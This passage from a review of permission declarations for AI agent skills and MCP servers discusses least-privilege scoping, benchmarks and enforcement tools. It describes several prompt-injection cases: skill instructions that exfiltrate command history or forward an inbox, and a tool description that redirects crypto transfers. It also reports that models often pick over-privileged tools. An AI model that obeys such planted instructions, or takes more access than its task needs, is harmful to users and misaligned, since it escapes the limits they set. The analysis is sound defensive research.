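If `action` is "listdir", the line lists a folder, and if it is "remove", the line deletes a file. When the value comes from a settings file that isn't available to the analysis, a cautious tool has to allow for every possible value. It will reject the script unless the manifest permits deletion and many other operations, even if the settings file has only ever contained "listdir".

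A tool that reports only what it can identify will accept the script and may miss the deletion. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis misses calls of this kind. Such calls are common in ordinary software. Felt and colleagues found the Java equivalent, reflection, in 61% of 900 Android apps. In 12% of the 900, Stowaway could not determine what at least one reflective call did. Missing a call has the opposite effect in Stowaway, making a permission that the app uses look unnecessary. Stowaway flagged 53% of the apps with unresolved calls as having unnecessary permissions, compared with 33% of the others. Felt and colleagues suspect that some of the difference comes from false alarms and some from permissions that really are unnecessary.

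Skills also contain prose instructions, which an analysis of the scripts doesn't cover. Metere therefore separates the two. A script's possible effects follow from its text, but a model's next tool call depends on its training, the prompt and everything it has read during the session. In Wen and colleagues' example, the order to delete files is in the prose, so even a perfect analysis of the script would miss it. Wu and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues both use a language model to check the prose instructions, but this gives no guarantee.

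### Reading the files and running them

A reviewer can also run the software and watch what it does. Seeing a script that comes with version A open a shell is enough to show that `"shell": false` is untrue. But a thousand runs without a shell would not prove the statement true, because the next input might lead the script down a different path. Reading the code can reveal a path that no run has taken, but it may not establish that any input leads there.

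Pandey and colleagues had a model read each skill's files, then had an agent run all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded the agent's processes, tool calls and network activity. In most cases, a second model from a different company then assessed the recording. The table shows how many skills each method flagged. A skill counts as a threat if the method's own malice score was at least one half, and as a risk if the method produced at least one finding about exposure.

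| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Running only | 33 | 708 |
| Either method | 336 | 3,339 |

Both methods, reading a skill and running it, flagged 3% of the skills that at least one flagged as threats and 29% of those that at least one flagged as risks. Pandey and colleagues argue that the two methods detect different things. Reading identified unvetted outside components in 703 skills, while running identified them in one. This makes sense because a dependency without a fixed version is visible in the text and may behave normally when it runs. Running was better at detecting a compromise that spread beyond the component where it began, which it found in 730 skills, compared with 526 for reading.

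This argument shows that the methods have different strengths, but not that either method's flags are correct. Two unreliable methods would also disagree often. Without an independent set of correct answers, the study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from error.

The sandbox results have further weaknesses. Most skills ran only once, and a single session uses a small part of what a skill contains. Some skills include a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration, but the agent never ran these scripts because none of the skills' other files refer to them. The sandbox also had no open internet access, which may have stopped some skills before they did anything notable.

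Most runs also had no control run, in which the same agent works without the skill. In a smaller group that did have one, the agent ran shell commands and read environment variables in every control run, so seeing these actions in a run with the skill is not evidence of what the skill does.

This casts doubt on one of the study's comparisons. Half of the skills appeared able to use a shell, but the sandbox recorded shell commands for only 518. Pandey and colleagues attribute the gap to how little a single session exercises. But the sandbox also recorded environment reads for 518 skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the files of 518 skills in place of Claude Haiku 4.5. The match may be a coincidence, but if these are the same skills, the figure mostly reflects how the researchers processed one batch.

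The most direct evidence of under-declaration also lacks a control run. Among the 770 skills with a tool list, the sandbox recorded 91 using at least one of the five classes of capability, and 54 of those used a class missing from their list. The agent may have done some of this on its own initiative, not because of the skill. A stronger test would give the agent the same task with and without the skill and repeat it with different inputs, including some chosen to reach the undeclared code that the first model had found by reading.

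## Judging whether the declared authority is needed

A declaration can match the code exactly and still permit far more than the user's task requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, which records a person's focused work sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the last seven days, the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect network settings and the user's command history and send those out too. If the skill's author disclosed all of this in the description, the declaration would be true, but the agent would still not need to send anyone the user's command history to draw the chart.

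### Which job the authority is for

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Which privileges are necessary depends on how the job is defined. Organisations have usually defined it by role, so everyone in accounts gets the same access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they did this because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software could work out a new set of permissions each time.

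SkillScope, a tool by Wu, Wang and colleagues, checks each action against the user's current request. In their main example, a skill called repo-assistant analyses code repositories. One user asks for an analysis that takes the host machine's environment into account and wants the report sent to a configured address. Another wants only a local summary of risky recent changes. In both cases, the skill reads environment files, which may contain secret keys, and uploads its report. These actions are appropriate for the first request but excessive for the second.

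The formal test applies to sensitive actions, such as reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. For an action a and a user's prompt p:

OverPriv(a, p) = ¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)

Auth(a, p) holds if the user's request covers the action's operation, data, destination and side effects. Unnec(a, p) holds if the skill can still complete the task without the action. The shortened run must keep the core steps and side effects that the user asked for, and its output must still meet the user's goal, although the wording may differ.

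An action can fail either half of the test while passing the other. Suppose a skill can only produce a summary by logging in with a colleague's password. Removing the login would break the task, so the login is necessary, but the user never authorized it. The removal test can also mislead when a skill fetches the same data in two ways. Removing either one leaves the task intact, so both count as unnecessary, but removing both would break the skill.

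SkillScope found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. It first looked for actions that seemed out of place given the skill's declared function, and found at least one in 8,328 skills. It then generated user requests from each skill's structure and tested the suspicious actions under those requests. The 9.6% is therefore the share of skills that do more than some plausible request needs. It does not measure how often real users make such requests. It may also be too low, because the first stage could miss an upload that the skill's author openly describes, even if most requests don't need it.

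The tool's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.5% on 200 skills that the researchers labelled by hand. Half of those skills were over-privileged, so the score would probably be lower in a real marketplace, as it would for DCIChecker, whose test set was also balanced.

The repo-assistant author has to write its declaration before any user has made a request. If some users need the upload, the declaration has to include it, which makes it too broad for everyone else. A reviewer of the declaration can only judge whether the authority suits the stated purpose, because there is no task yet to judge it against.

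Sometimes even the request doesn't show what authority the agent needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) discusses tasks of the form "read this file and follow the instructions in it", where nobody can know the required authority until someone opens the file. It proposes that the agent resolve such references before submitting the task to the servers that will authorize its calls. If the agent skips this step, the system should ask the user for permission.

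### Five levels of narrowing

There are at least five levels at which someone can narrow an agent's authority. Version A of the issue summariser's manifest covers only one of them fully:

| Level | What it limits | Can version A express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent has | Yes, `tools` names two |
| Call | Whether a particular call may go ahead at that moment | No |
| Argument | The values the agent passes to a tool | Partly: `repositories` fixes the repository, but no field limits `list_issues` to open issues |
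| Data | Which content the agent may receive or pass on | No |
| Delegation | What authority a helper agent receives | No |

Version A's purpose mentions only open issues, but its other fields also permit reading closed ones. The agent may also read a password that somebody pasted into an issue. The developer can't exclude closed issues or pasted passwords without a richer format.

The call level matters most in long tasks. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It needs the second file for only one phase, but a fixed list of permitted files would let it access that file for the whole run. A later prompt injection could exploit the leftover access.

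A similar problem arises when an agent delegates work to helpers. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that a single policy for the whole task cannot give two agents different authority. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports a case in which a main agent had to decide whether satellite images, survey data and legal documents justified a boundary change. An ordinary model gave each of its three helpers a whole directory and three tools. A model trained to delegate narrowly gave the legal helper one PDF and the image helper two scene files and a metadata table, each with a single tool for reading. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, and the ordinary model completed four. This shows that a narrow grant can work, but one scenario can't show how often it would cause a task to fail.

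### Whether there is a smallest grant

A task may not have exactly one "least set of privileges", because people choose from the scopes that a vendor offers, which might not include one that fits. If they could grant operations individually, the least set for any fixed method of doing the task would be the operations that method uses.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examines what follows from this. The argument uses the same footprints as the containment test:

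- M(s) is the set of operations that a scope s authorizes.
- A grant F is a set of scopes, and its footprint A(F) is the union of their M(s).
- A task T is a set of operations, and F is *sufficient* for T if T ⊆ A(F).
- A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own.

A task may have several minimal grants with different footprints. None of these footprints contains another, because a grant is not minimal if its footprint contains a smaller one that is sufficient. Mathematicians call such a set an *antichain*.

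Suppose a code host offers only two scopes, and an account has 25 repositories and 40 tools, as in the earlier example. One scope permits the two issue-reading tools in every repository, for a total of 50 tool-repository pairs. The other permits all 40 tools on example-org/website, for a total of 40 pairs. Either scope is enough for version A's task, and they share only the two pairs that the task needs. The first also exposes the issues of every other repository, and the second also lets the agent delete the website's files. The second scope has fewer pairs, but neither is the smaller grant in the sense of containment, because each permits pairs that the other does not.

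The vendor could remove the dilemma by offering the overlap as a separate scope, roughly as GitHub does with fine-grained tokens. Xu shows that such a scope is always possible in principle, because both footprints cover the task. But for 28% to 46% of the incomparable pairs in the main samples, the new scope would have to span services or areas that the vendor's catalogue separates.

### How often the minimum is not unique

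Xu tested the idea on two published catalogues. Google lists the scopes that authorize each of 23,852 methods across 517 programming interfaces, and any one of the scopes listed for a method is enough to authorize it. Microsoft publishes a similar table of 919 permissions for Graph, the interface to its workplace services. Software then enumerated the minimal grants for each task.

| Catalogue and tasks | Tasks | No unique minimum |
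|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting as an application | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |

None of these tasks came from a deployed agent. Each Google task groups all the methods that need a scope for one kind of resource, and each Graph task groups endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) whose paths begin the same way. Real agents may need fewer operations, or a mixture from several resources, and Xu knows of no public record that would show how often. The percentages therefore describe only the catalogues. The third row is based on only 24 tasks.

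The tenfold gap between the two companies suggests that the result depends heavily on how a vendor divides its permissions. In a third collection, of 1,263 interface descriptions, Xu found no task without a unique minimum. However, those descriptions mostly record how a program logs in, so they contain little information about how much authority it then has.

One of the Google cases concerns BigQuery, a service for storing and querying large datasets. An agent that needs to read a project's metadata can use either of two minimal grants:

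| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods authorized | 286 | 565 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The first scope covers about half as many methods as the second, but half of them can change something. The second, Google's read-only credential, reaches nearly three times as many services and, despite its name, includes 61 state-changing methods. Some of the 61 may be harmless, because Xu classified methods mainly by the type of web request they use.

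A company that fears damaged tables would choose the read-only scope, and one that fears leaks would probably choose `bigquery`. But if a company uses no Google service except BigQuery, the other services may hold little for the agent to read, and the wide scope is then less risky than it appears in the table.

Xu compared pairs of incomparable grants on four measures: the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. In 28.7% of the Google pairs, and in 23.4% and 15.7% of the pairs in the two larger Graph samples, one grant was smaller on one measure but larger on another. In almost all the other pairs, one grant was at least as small on every measure and smaller on at least one. It is therefore reasonable to prefer one grant in most incomparable pairs, even though the containment test can't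 identify which.

An application that lists and creates OAuth permission grants through Graph can use a permission that covers 355 endpoints or one that covers 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, the top of its privilege scale. In the two larger samples, the scale gave equal ratings to 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs. But it also gave equal ratings to 61% of the pairs in which one grant's footprint strictly contained the other's, so most of the problem is that four levels are too coarse, whether or not the grants are comparable.

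### How six models chose

Xu also asked six frontier models, each from a different vendor, to choose among sufficient grants. In the first two rounds, every option was minimal, and the models saw either the permission names alone or the names with the number of operations each permission authorized. In a third round, on 285 Graph tasks, the options included larger grants, and the models were instructed to pick the one that gave the least additional authority. "Dominated" in the table means that another option was at least as small on all four measures and smaller on at least one.

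| What the models saw | Picked a minimal grant | Picked the fewest operations | Picked a dominated grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal grants, names only | Always, by design | 54.6% | 32.3% |
| Minimal grants, with operation counts | Always, by design | 79.9% | 12.9% |
| Minimal and larger grants | 99.0% | 74.1% | 22.1% |

The models were almost perfect in the third round by the usual standard of over-privilege, but more than a fifth of their choices were worse than another option on at least one measure and better on none. Showing the operation counts helped considerably in the earlier rounds, and a designer can easily add them to a prompt.

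The models were also inconsistent. When Xu repeated a question five times with some randomness in their answers, the models made the same choice every time in 73.7% of cases. A deployed agent's task is harder than these tests because it must write its own request, and it may ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist.

Requesting scopes one step at a time, as the Model Context Protocol recommends, seems to add little excess authority. Xu simulated 23,448 Google workflows in which the agent took the narrowest minimal grant at each step. The agent ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

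### How benchmarks fix the right answer

The results of a least-privilege benchmark depend on the method used to decide which answers are correct.

In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) place skills and tools on a five-level ladder, from observing to bulk or administrative control, without showing the levels to the model. The correct skill is the lowest one that can do the job, and they designed the collection so that only one skill qualifies. Reviewers who checked 200 labels agreed on 193. According to Xu, most of the disagreements were about whether one coarse tool or several fine ones was the true minimum, the same difficulty that appears in the vendors' catalogues.

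In the first of two tests, ten models from spring 2026 chose a skill for each request, with no instruction to keep privileges low. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill that was too powerful. Failure rates were 3.3% to 16.7% when the request made the necessary authority fairly clear, but rose to 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording hinted at a broader scope than the task needed. These figures are hard to compare with the 99.0% in Xu's test, where the models had explicit instructions to minimise authority and a short list of options.

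In the second test, the models received a skill's full documentation and chose tools for a request. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%, and Li and colleagues conclude that models treat stated limits as advice. The scoring overstates the failure rates because it counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even a low-privilege one that the skill allows.

They also say that models almost never fail by being too cautious, but their failure rate leaves out answers that omit a necessary tool. Subtracting exact matches and counted failures from 100% shows that 17% to 29% of answers in the second test omitted one, depending on the model. The models therefore often requested too little as well as too much.

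Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, found both errors in frontier models too. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 command-line tasks and is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name in *Beyond OAuth*. The model reads the task, inspects the environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write and execute. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs test whether the agent can finish the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

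The models often left out access that the task required while granting access that was sensitive or unused. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore not solve the problem, since it might then leave out more of the necessary permissions. Extra reasoning didn't help either. It made each model err more consistently in its usual direction, either too broad or too tight. Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task to list everything it might need, then checks each entry and removes what it can't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too tight, and it made attacks succeed less often on every model tested.

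A task may have more than one correct policy, because two agents can do it by different routes. Xu's antichains are a separate problem, since they arise even when the route is fixed. AuthBench chooses the smallest sufficient policy, which works for scoring but hides any choice between policies that expose different things.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of its 11 agents did so in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. The benchmark excludes scenarios in which reviewers couldn't tell which tool had more privilege. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves out cases like BigQuery.

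*OverAct* (2026) counts a tool as necessary only if the literal wording of the user's request directly entails it. An agent asked to summarise the open issues would fail this standard if it also looked up a linked pull request, though some users might welcome the extra context. In the paper's human evaluation, people did not positively value most of the extra calls, especially when the request was precise. This gives the literal standard some support, but less for vague requests, where the user may be relying on the agent to fill in the details.

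*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out permissions instead of scoring a model's choice. It is designed to restrict agents on users' accounts without hand-written policies and without trusting a language model to do the restricting. As Xu describes it, the system orders the scopes of ten applications by containment, selects the lowest-cost sufficient set, and asks the user to approve it. If several minimal sets exist, the choice depends on the cost model. For the BigQuery task, assigning a cost to every method would favour `bigquery`, while assigning one only to methods that change something would favour the read-only scope. The user would see one proposal and might never learn that there was another.

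### Which grants software can reject

When two grants are both sufficient and one strictly contains the other, software can reject the larger without anyone deciding which risk matters more. The larger grant can't be safer on any measure of risk that never falls when an agent gains an operation. Software can reject version B in favor of version A for this reason, or a classic `repo` token when a fine-grained token for one repository is sufficient. The models in Xu's third round avoided nearly all such grants, so avoiding them seems fairly easy for software or for a model that is given the alternatives.

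When neither grant contains the other, software can still reject one that is dominated on the chosen measures, but the verdict is only as reliable as those measures. Xu's four measures don't include data sensitivity, so software could prefer a grant with six operations on payroll records to one with 200 operations on public web pages. If an organisation adds a measure for sensitivity, some grants that were dominated no longer will be, because each grant in the pair will be better on at least one measure.

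A person has to resolve the remaining conflicts by stating a preference, such as accepting wider read access to avoid write access. Xu recommends that systems show the competing grants to whoever approves the request, and MiniScope already has an approval step where it could do this. An organisation could also write its preference into the reference policy for a given kind of agent, so that two reviewers of the BigQuery request don't approve different scopes.

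## Whether anything enforces the declaration

A permission declaration limits an agent only if some program reads it and blocks anything it doesn't list. Without that enforcement, an agent can do far more than its declaration allows, even if the organisation chose the smallest sufficient grant and recorded it accurately. Several fields that look like limits have other functions.

### Hints, grants and restrictions

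Let P be the set of operations that an agent can perform in its deployment, and let U be the part of P that it can perform without asking anyone. A declaration d, with footprint A(d), can affect these sets in three ways:

- A *restriction* reduces P to P ∩ A(d). The software refuses every operation outside the footprint.
- A *grant* enlarges U to U ∪ (P ∩ A(d)) and leaves P unchanged. Operations outside the footprint still go through the usual confirmation.
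- A *hint* has no fixed effect on either set. A model, a person or a client may take it into account.

Take the earlier account with 40 tools and 25 repositories, and a client that asks the user before every call:

| Software treats the manifest as | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| A hint, which the client ignores | 1,000 pairs available, all with a prompt | The same |
| A grant | 1,000 available, 2 of them without a prompt | 1,000 available, all without a prompt |
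| A restriction | 2 available, both with a prompt | 1,000 available, all with a prompt |

As a restriction, version B is merely useless. As a grant it does harm, because it removes every prompt.

A reviewer can often tell whether a field is a restriction or a grant by having the agent try something that isn't listed. A refusal indicates a restriction, and a prompt for approval suggests a grant. An OAuth scope is a restriction by this test, since GitHub refuses a request outside the token's scopes even if the user has approved it in the client. A deny list is also a restriction, but it leaves open everything it doesn't name.

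### Tool annotations as hints

The annotations on MCP tools entered the standard in March 2025. Four of them describe behaviour:

| Flag | What `true` means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | `false` |
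| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | `true` |

A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool, warn the user before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent call that failed, or check an open-world tool's output for planted instructions.

The project's developers disagreed about whether to include such flags. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, wrote during the review that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. According to Model Context Protocol, the project compromised by calling every annotation a hint, requiring clients to treat hints as untrusted by default, and letting each client determine how far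 to rely on a server's hints based on information about the server.

The defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. All four are cautious, so any departure from them tells the client that it can skip a prompt, drop a warning, retry freely or check the output less carefully. A dishonest server has the most to gain from these changes. Hints that call for more caution are safer. Some clients don't apply the cautious defaults strictly, and an explicit `destructiveHint: true` may add a warning in those clients. If the flag is wrong, the user sees one unnecessary prompt.

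The compromise works best when the client has some independent reason to trust the server, such as when a company runs its own servers behind a login. Most clients don't make this distinction and treat any installed server as trusted. If such a client also skips the prompt for any tool marked read-only, the hint effectively lets the server's developer grant permission to their own tool.

A client can also use hints to restrict tools, for example by blocking open-world tools once the session has read private data. The client enforces this block, but it covers only the tools whose developers labelled them correctly. GitHub's server offers a firmer restriction, a read-only mode that about 17% of its users have enabled.

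Five proposals for new annotations were open in March 2026, and two of them had reached the draft stage. The charter of the Tool Annotations Interest Group, published by Model Context Protocol, lists the number of proposals as six. The group includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, and it can only make recommendations. It is also considering whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether a tool's results should carry them. Labels on results would help with a tool such as an email search, which may return a colleague's message on one call and a stranger's on the next.

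The project has suggested testing new proposals by asking whether the annotation is valuable only when it is true. If so, it is a contract rather than a hint and belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime. A flag stating that a tool never sends data out would count as a contract.

### A skill's `allowed-tools` field

In at least one major client, Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field, where skill authors list tools, grants permission to use them. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill. The grant ends when the user sends the next message, although the skill's instructions stay in the model's context. According to the documentation, the field "does not restrict which tools are available". The user's own permission settings govern tools the skill doesn't list, so if those settings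 already allow file edits, a skill that lists only `Read` can edit files without asking.

The grant also applies in folders the user has never marked as trusted, so someone who copies a stranger's repository and runs Claude Code there may be using permissions the stranger wrote. Anthropic advises reading the `allowed-tools` field of any skill in a repository first. An organisation can set Claude Code to ignore the field in project and personal skills and apply only the organisation's own rules.

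People can easily mistake the field for a limit, because "allowed" usually implies that the rest is forbidden. The summary table in the Agent Skills *Specification* describes the field as listing "pre-approved tools the skill may use", and a reader who overlooks "pre-approved" will see a complete list. Tutorials add to the confusion. Claude Ninja's *allowed tools* warns that listing `Bash(*)` removes "the safety boundary for shell access". It also presents a skill that "never modifies anything", whose list contains tools for reading and searching. In Claude Code, that list would not stop the skill from modifying a file. An author who doesn't know this may publish a skill as read-only in good faith.

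In Claude Code, the `disallowed-tools` field removes the named tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. But it isn't one of the six fields in the *Specification*, and uploading a skill that contains it to Anthropic's web service causes an error. The shared format therefore lets authors request fewer prompts but doesn't let them limit their own skill.

Whether a restriction like this is enforced also depends on the client version. Correctless' *Disallowed-Tools Frontmatter*, a third-party project's documentation, notes that Claude Code silently ignored the field before version 2.1.150. Its example skill removes four tools for editing and creating files but pre-approves shell commands that begin with `find`. Since `find` can also delete the files it matches, the skill can still destroy files unless the client examines the command more closely.

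In GitHub Agentic Workflows, another setting can override the developer's list of allowed tools. When a workflow uses Claude Code, the compiler passes that list to the agent. According to GitHub, the agent can normally reach only those tools, presumably because no one is present to approve others. If the workflow also requests an unrestricted shell, the compiler switches Claude Code to `bypassPermissions` mode, in which it silently ignores the list and can use every tool the MCP gateway offers. Turning on the shell, as in version D, would therefore also remove the two-tool limit.

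An earlier release always used that mode. An issue in the project's GitHub repository pointed out that the documentation still presented tool lists as a key security feature. The workflows were valid, and someone comparing a list with the task might have judged the list narrow enough.

Enforcement also depends on which agent runs the workflow. If a workflow declares only the tool for fetching web pages and runs on OpenAI's Codex, the agent can also search the web, because Codex provides the two functions together. GitHub documents that Claude gets web search only if the workflow declares it.

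### AgentBound: a container for each MCP server

Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine with all of that user's privileges. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, propose a manifest for each server and a program that enforces it. The process has three stages:

1. **Writing the manifest.** An agent running GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a list of capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network, from a fixed vocabulary. It does this five times. GPT-5 then merges the drafts, and the server's developer is supposed to check the result.
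2. **Obtaining consent.** Before the server starts, the user makes each capability specific by approving, for example, read access to one folder and connections to one web address. If the agent requests a permission that no capability in the manifest covers, the program stops.
3. **Running the server.** The server starts in a container with no privileges except those the user approved. Only the approved folders are visible, only the approved environment variables are set, and a firewall blocks all other network addresses.

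Much of the narrowing happens in the second stage. Of the manifests generated for 296 popular servers, 83% declared outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables and 74% reading files. Capabilities this common hardly distinguish one server from another, but a particular folder or address does.

The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on few replies. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't respond. The reported percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open, and 17 out of 21 is 81%. Even assuming the developers who replied were typical, a standard 95% interval for that share runs from about 60% to 92%. Some developers objected that the manifests allowed too much access. One said the server didn't need to read files, and another wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server used.

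Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%. This measure is generous because it counts capabilities that both manifests omit, such as the camera, as agreements. Only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest lacked. If the manifests were enforced, such omissions would break part of the server rather than expose the user, so the developer would have a reason to fix them, as Android developers did.

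Bühler and colleagues then ran malicious servers in the containers. They wrote one of these servers to steal the private key a user logs in with. It could read the key but not send it when network access was blocked, and it couldn't read the key when the file was hidden. Of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, the containers stopped 8, failed to stop 5, and partly stopped one that combined several attacks.

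A fake map server, for instance, switched to an attacker's address while running, and the firewall blocked the connection. An attack using a time server succeeded. The server's tool description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, and the model could follow them through another server that had permission to make transfers. An attack on a database through the server's normal connection also succeeded.

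These results show what a well-chosen manifest can block. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing, and one tester gave all the consents. A user who approves a whole home folder would have less protection. The containers also install each server's package before they switch on the firewall. A package can run scripts while it installs, so a malicious one may briefly have unrestricted network access.

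The overhead is low. Starting a server in a container took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, and each operation took less than a millisecond longer on average. Generating manifests twice for all 296 servers cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

### SkillGuard: a check before each tool call

A container around an MCP server does not control what a skill's instructions lead the agent to do with its other tools. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against the skill's manifest before the call runs. Each manifest entry names a capability, such as sending data to the web, and an effect, which is to allow it, ask for confirmation or deny it. An entry can also set conditions, such as limiting file access to the current project. To check a call, SkillGuard works out which capability it needs and looks for a matching entry.

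Shell commands need extra analysis because one command can use several capabilities. SkillGuard has a second model read the command and any scripts it refers to, and list the capabilities they require, so the protection depends on how accurately that model reads the code. In one test, an attacker had added an instruction to a Word-document skill to run a "backup" script that sent the document to the attacker's server. The model found that the script posted data to the web, which the manifest didn't declare, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

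Pan and colleagues wrote the manifests for their tests by hand. Two of them independently examined the safe version of each skill, sometimes running it, and then resolved their disagreements. Most skills will probably get less care than this. They tested 50 cases on three agents, with an attack either blended into the skill's normal instructions or inserted openly. The table shows results without SkillGuard, then with it. The task scores and times come from different sets of runs, and a few destructive cases have no task score.

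| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Open attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39, then 27 | 28, then 18 | 39, then 39 (of 42) | 258 s, then 343 s |
| Codex CLI | 12, then 3 | 24, then 7 | 40, then 32 (of 41) | 190 s, then 365 s |
| Claude Code | 2, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 29, then 29 (of 41) | 338 s, then 193 s |

Across the three agents, the success rate of blended attacks fell from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of open attacks fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. More than half of the blended attacks that had worked before still worked.

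The effect on legitimate work was very uneven. Codex's task completion rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but a user who lost one task in five would probably disagree and might turn the system off. The researchers suggest that the manifests lacked some capabilities Codex needed. If so, a manifest that suits one agent's way of working can be too narrow for another agent running the same skill. SkillGuard also used about 25% more tokens on average. Claude Code became faster because it tended to stop after a refusal, while the other two agents tried again.

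Some attacks succeeded because they needed only declared permissions. One used an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The manifest already let the skill send email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Another had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document it was already supposed to edit. Pan and colleagues recommend listing permitted web addresses in the manifest. That would have stopped some attacks, but probably not the forwarding, because normal and stolen messages go through the same email service, so the manifest would have to limit who the skill can email.

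Pan and colleagues say in one place that the user decides whether to allow a skill's undeclared action, and in another that SkillGuard blocks it. By the definitions above, the manifest is a grant in the first case and a restriction in the second. In the tests, undeclared actions were blocked, and declared actions that needed confirmation were approved automatically. Pan and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound on the protection because a real user might refuse a suspicious request. That holds only if SkillGuard keeps blocking undeclared actions. If it asks the user about them instead, someone who approves almost everything could let through attacks that were blocked in the tests.

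### Signatures and verification levels

An enforced manifest is safe to use even if its author lied, because the software blocks anything the manifest leaves out. When a declaration is a grant, the operator needs a reason to believe it, and a digital signature is a common candidate.

To sign a skill, a person or company combines its files with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those files. If someone changes a single character afterwards, the check fails, so signatures are a good defence against the silent changes described under drift. But neither signing nor checking involves running or interpreting the skill. A developer can sign a manifest with `"shell": false` together with a script that opens a shell, and the signature will be valid. It proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered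 it since, so the operator at least has someone to hold responsible.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds a manifest field that states how thoroughly anyone has checked the skill. The level in that field determines when a person must approve an action that the software cannot undo, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file. Reversible actions go through a buffer that can restore the earlier state.

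| Level | Basis | Irreversible actions that need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All, declared or not |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared capabilities | Only undeclared ones |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with agents instructed to be destructive | Only undeclared ones, and the software checks its records during the session |
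| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for tested |

The operator's side sets the level before a session begins, and the agent cannot raise it. An attestation at the "declared" level is still a signed claim about the skill's behaviour as well as its origin, and its value depends on how carefully the signer examined the skill. Metere acknowledges that the "formal" level is an aspiration.

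This scheme is meant to save the operator's attention. Metere argues that people who have to approve every irreversible action will soon approve them all without reading. At the unverified level, the list of capabilities removes no prompts. At the higher levels, the list grants those capabilities, and someone other than the skill's author has to justify the grant.

His account, like SkillGuard's, is unclear about how undeclared capabilities are handled. In one passage the software denies them outright, but in another they go to the usual approver, who may be a person. Anyone implementing either design would have to choose between the two.

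The "tested" level also establishes less than its name suggests. The test compares the changes that occurred in a set of files with the log of actions that the software approved and carried out. A skill passes if the two match by operation and target. This would expose a deletion that bypassed the approval step, or a log entry for something that never happened. But the test doesn't check the changes against the manifest, so an undeclared change passes if somebody approved it and the software logged it.

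Metere reports no errors in 27,000 simulated runs. In the runs without a planted fault, the software approved every irreversible action that the destructive agents requested, and all those runs passed. The planted faults were the four kinds that the comparison must detect by definition. The result shows that the check works as designed, not that a skill that passes is safe. Metere notes that the check can't detect harmful text written to an approved file, or data that an agent reads and secretly sends out. He works for the company behind the software, and no outside group has reproduced the results.

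### The case for sandboxing alone

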